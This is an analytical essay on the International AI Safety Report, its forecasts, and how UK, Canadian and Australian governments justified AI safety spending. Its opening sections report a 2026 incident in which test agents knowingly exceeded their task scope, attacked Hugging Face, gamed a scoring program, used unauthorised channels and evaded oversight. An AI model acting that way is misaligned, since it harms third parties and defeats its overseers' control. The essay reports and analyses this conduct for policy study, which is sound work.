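Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept only the first. They argue that the system did exactly what its makers had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes every legitimate way of reaching it and barely enforces the rules. They think talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They also object to phrases that imply motives, such as the statement that agents "willingly"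 took risks for the group, and say the agents' written reasoning is only plausible text, which readers should not take as evidence of intentions.

The case for the second explanation rests on what the agents wrote and then did. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. This is worrying whether or not they had intentions in the human sense, because an engineer who wants to predict what an agent will do next needs to know whether it will stop at a limit it has correctly identified.

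The two explanations could both be right. A properly isolated test would have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do, and agents that kept to their tasks would not have exploited the gaps. Better isolation should end such incidents if poor security was the main cause, but if the main cause was how the models were trained, the incidents should recur in new forms as models improve.

More cases soon followed. In August, a UK safety evaluation found that agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). In September, OpenAI disclosed six more instances of models acting deceptively (Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). OpenAI also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to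 keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These cases favour the second explanation, though people were probably also looking harder for such behaviour by then.

The misalignment seems to have been fairly narrow. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a scoring program. This closely matches the interim report's account of models that learn to meet a measurable objective in ways their developers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to escape human control for its own sake.

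Greenblatt also notes that the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The outsiders with the best access therefore could not examine this question, on which the first explanation depends.

The dispute matters for policy because Tucker and colleagues believe that corporate liability already gives governments enough grounds to act, without relying on a contested theory of catastrophe. They are probably right about incidents like this one, in which an identifiable company damaged another. The UN panel had already argued that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and how to handle losses too large for one firm to cover. The last problem is the most serious, because a company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it.

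### The loss-of-control statements after July 2026

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report stated what the AI systems of its day could do.

| Edition | Statement about the systems of the day | Time until the July incident | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | No significant risk of loss of control | 26 months | Held |
| 2025 report | No meaningful risk of active loss of control; some relevant abilities in rudimentary form | 17 months | Held |
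| 2026 report | Early signs of the relevant abilities, but too weak for loss of control | 5 months | Held for systems of late 2025; soon out of date as a guide to the newest ones |

The incident does not refute any of these statements, because the agents ran on newer models, chiefly one that OpenAI had not released. But the last statement was outdated within months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents still lost track of long tasks. By May, according to OpenAI, agents in training were using unauthorised message boards. In July, hundreds of agents kept joint projects going for days and divided the work among themselves.

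They also showed several of the ten abilities listed in the 2025 report, including planning and delegating, deception, evading oversight and hacking. Self-copying is also on the list but is not among METR's main findings.

The activity ended and OpenAI could still switch its systems off, so the incident was not a loss of control as any edition of the report defines it. The UN panel's definition is broader and covers any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI arguably lost control of some agents for several days. METR does not know why so many of the runs ended early on 12 July, so it is hard to say how much human intervention contributed.

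The 2026 report's most useful addition turned out to be its attention to the environment in which people deploy AI. The agents' abilities and tendencies would have mattered far less without shared infrastructure, impossible tasks and a route to the internet.

The Hugging Face attack weakens one of the sceptics' arguments in the 2026 report, that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It has little bearing on their other argument, that AI may never become capable enough for people to lose control of it permanently. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A sceptic could reply that people survive warning shots and can learn from them.

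This test could not prove the editions' statements about expert opinion wrong, because a statement that some experts find loss of control implausible and others do not is true as long as each camp has a few members. After the incident, the UN panel described expert opinion in much the same way. In a passage quoted by Tucker and colleagues, it writes that some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

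### The statements about pace

Some claims in the three editions about the pace of progress can be checked against later measurements. Most of those measurements appear in the UN panel's preliminary report, which takes them from the research organisation Epoch AI and from METR.

| Claim | Edition | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely" | May 2024 | Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 | Those experts were wrong |
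| Progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | 2024 and 2025 | Progress was rapid and sped up | Too broad to fail |
| The length of coding task that AI can complete doubles every seven months | February 2026 | METR's measure has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024 | Too slow |
| Experts' median forecast that AI will solve 75% of a set of FrontierMath problems by 2030 | February 2026 | 88% in 2026 | Overtaken within five months |
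| The largest training runs at the end of 2026 will use 40 to 100 times the computing power of those of 2023 | 2024; about 100 times in 2025 | No published total to compare it with | Not settled |

Epoch AI's index combines about 40 tests into one scale. The best models gained 8.1 points per year until April 2024 and 15.3 points per year after that. The speed-up began about a month before the interim report came out, so nobody could yet have seen it in the data.

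If the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every 4.6 months from half an hour at the end of 2025, it would reach about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, by the end of 2030. Doubling every seven months would bring it to 190 hours. The seven-month figure was for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and the rate may differ at other levels of reliability. Even so, a planner who relied on the 2026 report would have prepared for much weaker systems than the faster rate implies.

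The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest miss. The forecasters expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a level it passed in the year the forecast appeared. The panel's 88% covers the first three of FrontierMath's difficulty levels, so the two sets of problems may not match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Publishing the forecast was still better than leaving it out, because its number and date let readers see within months that the experts had been too cautious.

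Another forecast in the 2026 report has not come true so far. It concerned the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the previous six, which would require progress to be three times as fast. On Epoch AI's index, the pace has not quite doubled, although the index starts too late to cover the whole comparison period.

The projections of computing power are harder to check, because the leading companies seldom publish the figures for their newest models. Spending is an indirect indicator. According to the UN panel, the largest cloud companies' investment rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, as the 2025 report estimated, the 2026 spending would buy about 12 or 13 times as much as the 2023 spending. A training run 100 times as large would therefore need a much bigger share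 of the supply. That is possible, since chips remain in use for several years and companies can concentrate them on one model, but spending alone does not confirm the projection.

The UN panel still lists reliability, factual accuracy, physical tasks and complex projects with many steps as weaknesses of AI. These weaknesses have persisted while test scores rose sharply, roughly as the interim report's sceptics expected in 2024. But the sceptics also expected them to hold AI back more than they have.

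Some prominent forecasters have taken the top of the old range seriously for some time. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research during 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had for years given about even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of a somewhat harder milestone only by 2047.

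According to the UN panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters think this feedback loop will speed up AI progress further.

The scenario and Legg's estimate both give dates, so people can check them against events, which nobody could do with "slow, rapid or extremely rapid". Neither represents the field, though. The AI Futures Project is known for expecting fast progress, and Legg helps to run a company that is trying to build the technology.

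The 2025 report had tied the near-term risk of loss of control to extremely rapid progress, so a government that expects such progress cannot treat the warning as hypothetical. The UN panel makes a similar connection, writing that the feedback loop makes loss of control more likely because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

### The chair's response

Bengio's team does not appear to have revised the 2026 report in response to these events. Bengio himself has commented on them, and he had warned of part of the danger beforehand. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he said in New Delhi on 20 February that a key emerging risk was agents that can run for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Less than five months later, agents did all of these things at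 OpenAI.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio treats the incidents as misalignment and places them in a longer history of AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Twelve days later, he told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", while accepting that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. This goes well beyond the safety cases that the 2025 report described but did not recommend. He also wants a shared system for reporting incidents.

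He is entitled to these opinions, and the summer's events gave him good reason to voice them. But he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which may not recommend policy, and co-chairs the UN panel, which must not prescribe it. Two days earlier, the panel had been careful to offer only options drawn from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. A government that opposes licensing could now dismiss either assessment as the work of a campaigner. The report is more vulnerable to this charge because he has the final say on every sentence, whereas the panel's 40 members share responsibility for its text.

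## Public money for AI safety before and after each edition, 2023 to 2026

Bengio's team is not allowed to recommend budgets or laws, but a government can cite the Report to justify spending on AI safety or delaying it. Three tests help to show whether a government used the Report in this way: whether it made its decision after an edition appeared, whether the announcement, budget or business case cites the Report, and whether there is any sign that the Report changed the amount or purpose of the money.

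If a decision passes all three tests, the Report was a reason for the spending. If a government cites the Report for money it had already committed, it used the Report to justify the spending afterwards. Ministers could also use the Report as a reason to wait, by pointing to disagreement among experts or to a forthcoming edition, or they could not use it at all.

The table applies the tests to ten decisions in the UK, Canada and Australia. These countries are rich, English-speaking and have safety institutes, so they are not typical of the thirty or so behind the Report. The most important country missing from the comparison is the United States.

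| Decision | Sum | Latest edition or update | Cites the Report? | Changed amount or purpose? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, April 2023 | £100 million | None | No | No | None |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated yearly to the end of the decade | None | Only as a future project | No | None |
| Canada's institute, April 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None | No edition to cite | No | None |
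| UK grants announced in Seoul, May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million | Interim report, five days earlier | No | No sign | None visible |
| Canada's research programme, November 2024 | C$27 million | Interim report, six months earlier | Yes, but by the body running the programme | Purpose, possibly | Partial ground |
| UK institute's settlement, June 2025 | £240 million over four years | 2025 report, over four months earlier | Not in the science department's section | No sign | None visible |
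| UK Alignment Project, July 2025 | Over £15 million, public and private | 2025 report, six months earlier | Yes | No sign | Support, possibly a ground |
| Australia's institute, November 2025 | A$29.9 million | First Key Update, the month before | Not in the ministers' announcement | No sign | None visible |
| Increase in the Alignment Project, February 2026 | £12 million, public and private | 2026 report, 17 days earlier | No | No sign | None visible |
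| Extra money for the UK institute, October 2026 | £120 million | 2026 report, over eight months earlier | Not in the announcement's section on AI security | No sign | None visible |

Adding up the British rows could count some money twice, because the institute runs the Alignment Project and may pay for part of it from its own budget.

### Money committed before the first edition

The UK announced its £100 million taskforce on 24 April 2023, more than a year before the interim report. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for large AI models and on buying AI for public services. In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers gave mainly economic reasons, citing a prediction that this kind of AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade and research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. Safety mattered largely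 because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

By November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and testing, while the department took over the search for uses of AI in the public sector. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) refers readers to the government's October 2023 discussion paper for an account of the risks. The government's own review of the science, rather than Bengio's, therefore accompanied this change in what the money was for. Sunak announced the institute in the same month as the paper came out, so ministers had probably already decided on the change.

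DSIT also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. The government set up the institute alongside the Report, so the Report cannot have been the reason for it. But because the funding was conditional, later editions could have helped a sceptical Treasury to cut the budget if they found the risks shrinking, or helped the institute to ask for more if they found them growing.

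Canada also committed its money before the interim report. The government announced C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI safety institute on 16 April 2024, a month before the report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced creation of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion it set aside for AI in that year's budget. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a later briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, justifies the institute by citing the dangers described in the Bletchley Declaration and the discussions at the Seoul summit.

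Tech Policy Press's 2024 commentary *A welcome voice for Canada on the future of AI* attributes governments' lack of attention to AI risk to two gaps in knowledge: what the risks are and what to do about them. Its author saw these gaps as a reason to have an institute, not to hold back the money. The author also expected the forthcoming Report to help with questions such as how likely the risks were and how soon AI could far exceed human ability. The interim report gave no figure for either question.

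The British government used the publication of the interim report to advertise money it had already committed. In its press release of 17 May 2024, it said experts broadly agreed that improving our understanding of AI should be a priority, then described the AI Safety Institute and its initial £100 million. Nobody claimed that the interim report had led to the institute, but a reader could easily think that the science had endorsed it.

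### Announcements timed for the summits

The UK announced up to £8.5 million in research grants at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024, five days after the interim report. The government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* does not mention the report. Officials had already recruited a researcher to lead the programme and brought in two partner organisations, so they could hardly have designed it in those five days. When the programme opened for applications later that year, the institute offered £4 million in a first phase for about 20 projects, according to the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

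The subject of the grants does not suggest that the interim report prompted them either. They were for "systemic AI safety", the study of how institutions and infrastructure can adapt to AI. One suggested topic was how to curb fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them. The interim report described fake content as a risk but left political, legal and social measures out of its scope.

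Publication dates are an imperfect guide to the Report's influence on funding, because officials can learn from a draft. The Report's secretariat was partly based in the institute that ran the grants, so some of the institute's staff knew what the interim report contained before it was published. It may have influenced the grant programme even if officials did not mention it in a press release.

A decision that follows soon after an edition may also be unrelated to it. Bengio's team published five documents between May 2024 and February 2026. About 43% of the days between the interim report and the Treasury's announcement of 24 October 2026 fall within 90 days after one of those documents, so a government that chose its dates at random would often appear to be responding to the Report.

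Funding announcements are even more likely to follow a new edition by coincidence because ministers save them for summits, and the full editions come out shortly before summits to inform the discussions there. In February 2026, for example, British ministers announced on the last day of the New Delhi summit that the Alignment Project had grown to £27 million. The 2026 report had come out 17 days earlier, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not refer to it.

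Private money also funded part of the increase. The AI Security Institute put the new funding at £12 million, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the project's total. If all of OpenAI's contribution was new, it made up nearly half of the increase. OpenAI's contribution is not evidence of how the government used the Report.

### Canada's research roadmap

Canada comes closest to passing all three tests, though only for how it spent the money. When the government launched its institute on 12 November 2024, it gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, for a programme on AI safety. This was apparently part of the C$50 million announced that April. In *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, published on CIFAR's website, Brooks (2024) writes that the programme would use the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI as the "initial roadmap"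 for choosing its priorities. Only the interim edition existed at the time.

The Report is probably most useful to research funders. The Bletchley mandate asked Bengio's team to identify priorities for further research, and a funder can work directly from a list of unanswered questions. For example, a funder can treat expert disagreement about loss of control as a subject for research, while a legislator still has to decide what to do about it.

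This case is limited evidence because the statement comes from CIFAR, and the Government of Canada's release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), does not mention the Report. The release cites the Bletchley Declaration and gives disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of the risks. It also describes separate projects, run by the National Research Council, that follow the government's own priorities.

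The interim report was also so broad that using it as a roadmap ruled out very little. Brooks lists three kinds of work for the programme, all of which she says Canadian experts had already started: detecting disinformation made with AI, using AI safely in areas such as health care, and protecting privacy. All three fit within the interim report's scope, but CIFAR could easily have chosen them without the report.

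CIFAR had other reasons to pay attention to Bengio, who held a CIFAR chair, co-directed one of its research programmes and had founded Mila, one of the three institutes that would work with the new programme. The government quoted him in its release. CIFAR may have chosen the interim report because it was the best summary available, because it was by a colleague, or both.

If the programme took its priorities from the Report, it would be expected to give less attention to privacy and bias after the 2026 edition dropped them. CIFAR's website carries a headline from 28 March 2026, eight weeks after that edition, about more than $1 million in awards for "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety", meaning problems that involve both technology and society. One round of grants is weak evidence, and officials may have planned it long before, but it does not suggest that CIFAR had narrowed its interests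 to match the Report.

### The British settlement and the Australian institute

The Treasury set the UK institute's budget for the rest of the decade in June 2025, more than four months after the 2025 report. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gives the institute £240 million as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme of over £2 billion that also pays for computing power, support for British AI companies and training. The review's section on the science department does not cite the Report.

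In research plans published that October, DSIT (2025) divides the £240 million into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, down from £66 million in 2025–26. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the institute's £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a real-terms cut of roughly 16%.

The 2025 report warned that AI might advance extremely rapidly, and a Treasury official who took that possibility seriously would have had a reason to let the budget grow. Under the plans, the institute would instead have had less money to test the models of 2030 than it had for those of 2025. This looks more like officials keeping the 2023 promise of a steady yearly sum than like a decision to wait made after reading the report.

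Australia's decision also shows no connection to the Report. In the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (November 2025), ministers said the institute would assess new AI capabilities and advise on where laws might need updating, but they did not give a sum or mention the Report. Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025) later put the investment at A$29.9 million.

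In the same month, the Australian government published a summary of the second Key Update. Officials concluded that its findings highlighted "the need for further research and practical solutions". That would have been a good argument for a new institute, but ministers did not use it. The government does mention the Report on its *AI safety science* web page, in a passage on international engagement, and notes that Australian experts contributed to it.

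### What the Alignment Project took from the Report

The Alignment Project is the only one of the ten decisions whose government announcement cites a published edition. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend and respond to human oversight. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* cites the 2025 report as evidence that models were improving rapidly and showed PhD-level knowledge in some areas.

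Officials did not cite the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, although that is one of the main dangers the project addresses. They said that today's methods for controlling AI were "likely to be insufficient" for more capable systems. The 2025 report was less certain, describing the evidence as mixed on whether an important cause of misalignment would get worse.

The announcement also refers to a "growing global consensus" that alignment is among the most urgent technical challenges. This is defensible as a claim about research priorities, because most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted society to prioritize safety research more. But officials had taken one of the Report's less disputed findings and left out that experts disagreed about how likely a failure of alignment was and how dangerous it would be.

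It is hard to say whether the Report influenced the project. The 2025 report had called for more research on misalignment, and six months is long enough for it to have influenced a modest fund. But a sentence in a press release shows only that officials found the Report useful for presenting the project. The business case would be better evidence, especially if an early draft had proposed a different sum or subject. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, so he could have influenced the project without anyone consulting the Report.

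British ministers also often justified spending on safety by saying that people will not use AI they do not trust. The July 2025 announcement calls trust one of the largest barriers to adoption, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the point in February 2026. The UK government said its Challenge Fund for AI security research, which opened in March 2025, would increase public confidence and drive economic growth.

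Little of this argument comes from the Report, which does not cover the benefits of AI. The argument also does not depend on which experts are right about loss of control, because the economy loses something when people avoid a useful product out of fear, whether or not the fear is justified. A minister who relies on it can fund safety research without taking a position on any of the disputes the Report describes.

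### Money after the Hugging Face attack

The British government announced a much larger package on 24 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four days before *Budget 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026). *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents. These four items total £415 million. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) puts the whole package at about £600 million.

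The extra £120 million equals half of the institute's 2025 settlement. The Treasury's list does not include a period for spending it. If the institute spreads the money evenly over the same four years, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million. A year earlier, DSIT had planned only to maintain the institute's existing operations.

The Treasury's section on AI security does not mention the Report, so there is no sign that the 2026 edition led to the funding. It does not mention the Hugging Face attack either, and it was journalists who made that connection. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the money as coming amid growing concern after security incidents during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had put pressure on governments.

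The attack probably did help the institute's case, because it showed what can go wrong in a test of an advanced model, and testing such models is the institute's job. It also gives an obvious reason for the spending on cyber defence. But it does not explain the largest item, because the agents attacked computer systems and had nothing to do with biology. Each edition of the Report has covered both biological and cyber risks, so the package resembles the Report's list of dangers more closely than it resembles the events of July. That is also only weak evidence that the Report influenced the package, since British security officials would have known about both dangers without it.

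Companies are again contributing. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models to support the new biosecurity laboratory. That could exceed the £165 million of public money for the whole biosecurity initiative, though the credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. The arrangement also makes the government a partner of two companies whose models its own institute tests, a problem the Report cannot help ministers with.

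### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

British ministers used uncertainty about AI to justify both postponing legislation and spending money on research. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, Michelle Donelan accepted that some of the risks were "contentious and polarising", and said the institute would make the discussion more scientific and empirical. DSIT argued that governments could develop effective policy only if they understood AI better.

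The two positions are consistent. In the worked example of the evidence dilemma, a rule costs £10 billion, the harm would cost £1,000 billion, and the government can act now or wait for a test that may give a timely warning. If research raised the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%, its value would be the cost of the government's best choice without the research minus the cost of its best choice with it.

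| Chance of harm | Best choice with a 50% chance of a warning | Best choice with a 90% chance of a warning | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Wait, at £2.5 billion | Wait, at £0.5 billion | £2 billion |
| 5% | Act now, at £10 billion | Wait, at £5.5 billion | £4.5 billion |
| 20% | Act now, at £10 billion | Act now, at £10 billion | Nothing |

The research is worth most in the middle case, where the government is least sure whether to act. At 20%, the government should adopt the rule whatever the research might find. These figures are also invented, and real research has uses besides giving warnings. But the example shows why a minister who reads that experts disagree has an argument for funding a safety institute, even if the minister concludes that it is too early for a law. A better argument for cutting the institute's budget would be that its research was not producing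 useful answers.

The announcements of the taskforce, the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, the Seoul grants and the Alignment Project do not mention scientific uncertainty or a forthcoming edition as a reason to spend less. This is very weak evidence that no official used the Report to delay spending, because governments announce what they spend and seldom announce the requests they turn down. An official would have been more likely to make that argument in a committee hearing, a parliamentary debate or an internal budget paper, so whether anyone did remains an open question.

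Neither of the two decisions that could look like delay is clear evidence of it. The UK institute released less than half of the £8.5 million for the Seoul grants in the first phase and promised the rest "in due course", but funders commonly pay in stages to learn from early projects. The flat settlement of 2025 looks more like delay, since the government held the institute's budget down while AI was improving quickly. But the stated purpose was to maintain current operations, and neither the Spending Review's section on the science department nor the department's research plans mention doubt about the risks.

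The Australian government treated uncertainty about AI's progress as a reason to act rather than wait, but attached no money to that conclusion. On its web page about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, officials wrote that AI could slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and that this highlighted a further need for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage the risks and prepare society.

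### Influence through shared vocabulary

A defender of the Report could reply that these tests are the wrong way to measure its influence. Officials rarely change a budget soon after reading an assessment. They learn from it what the risks are called, which ones belong together and what researchers still do not know, and they use that knowledge in meetings that leave no public record. By the time they write a budget request, they may not remember where their ideas came from. On this view, the Report could greatly influence a government that never cites it.

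The reply is plausible, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence unless the words came from the Report. In November 2023, six months before the interim report, DSIT was planning to test for "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control". It listed deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The 2025 report makes the same distinction between abilities and tendencies, and its list of ten capabilities includes similar items. The Report may have taken some of this vocabulary from the institute, or both may have taken it from the same researchers.

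The same problem arises with the Treasury's announcement of October 2026, which says that the AI Security Institute will build "a shared scientific understanding". The phrase may not come from the Report. The UK government has described the Report in similar terms, but the countries at Bletchley had resolved to build such an understanding before Bengio's team started writing.

The term "evidence dilemma" is a better way to trace the Report's influence, because the 2025 report introduced it as its own name for the problem. California's advisers, a California Assembly committee and the UN panel later used the term or the passage that explains it. The term does not appear in either announcement of the Alignment Project, in the Australian ministers' announcement, or in the relevant sections of the 2025 Spending Review and the Treasury's 2026 package. This suggests that the Report has influenced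 how people argue about AI laws more than how they justify AI budgets. But the difference may only reflect the length of the documents, since legislative reports have more room than press releases to explain a concept.

Internal government papers would show more about whether the Report influenced spending. Good evidence of indirect influence would include a business case whose list of risks came from the 2025 report, a draft budget that officials revised after an edition came out, or minutes showing that officials had used the Report to choose between two projects. Researchers could also compare countries that nominated an adviser with similar countries that did not, although those that did were probably already more interested in AI safety.

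Even a small effect could make the Report worth its price. The two contracts with Mila came to £920,000, while the UK institute's four-year settlement is £240 million. If the Report helped officials spend 1% of that settlement on a useful project instead of a useless one, the gain would be £2.4 million, more than two and a half times what the contracts cost. A gain that size would be very hard to detect from published budgets.
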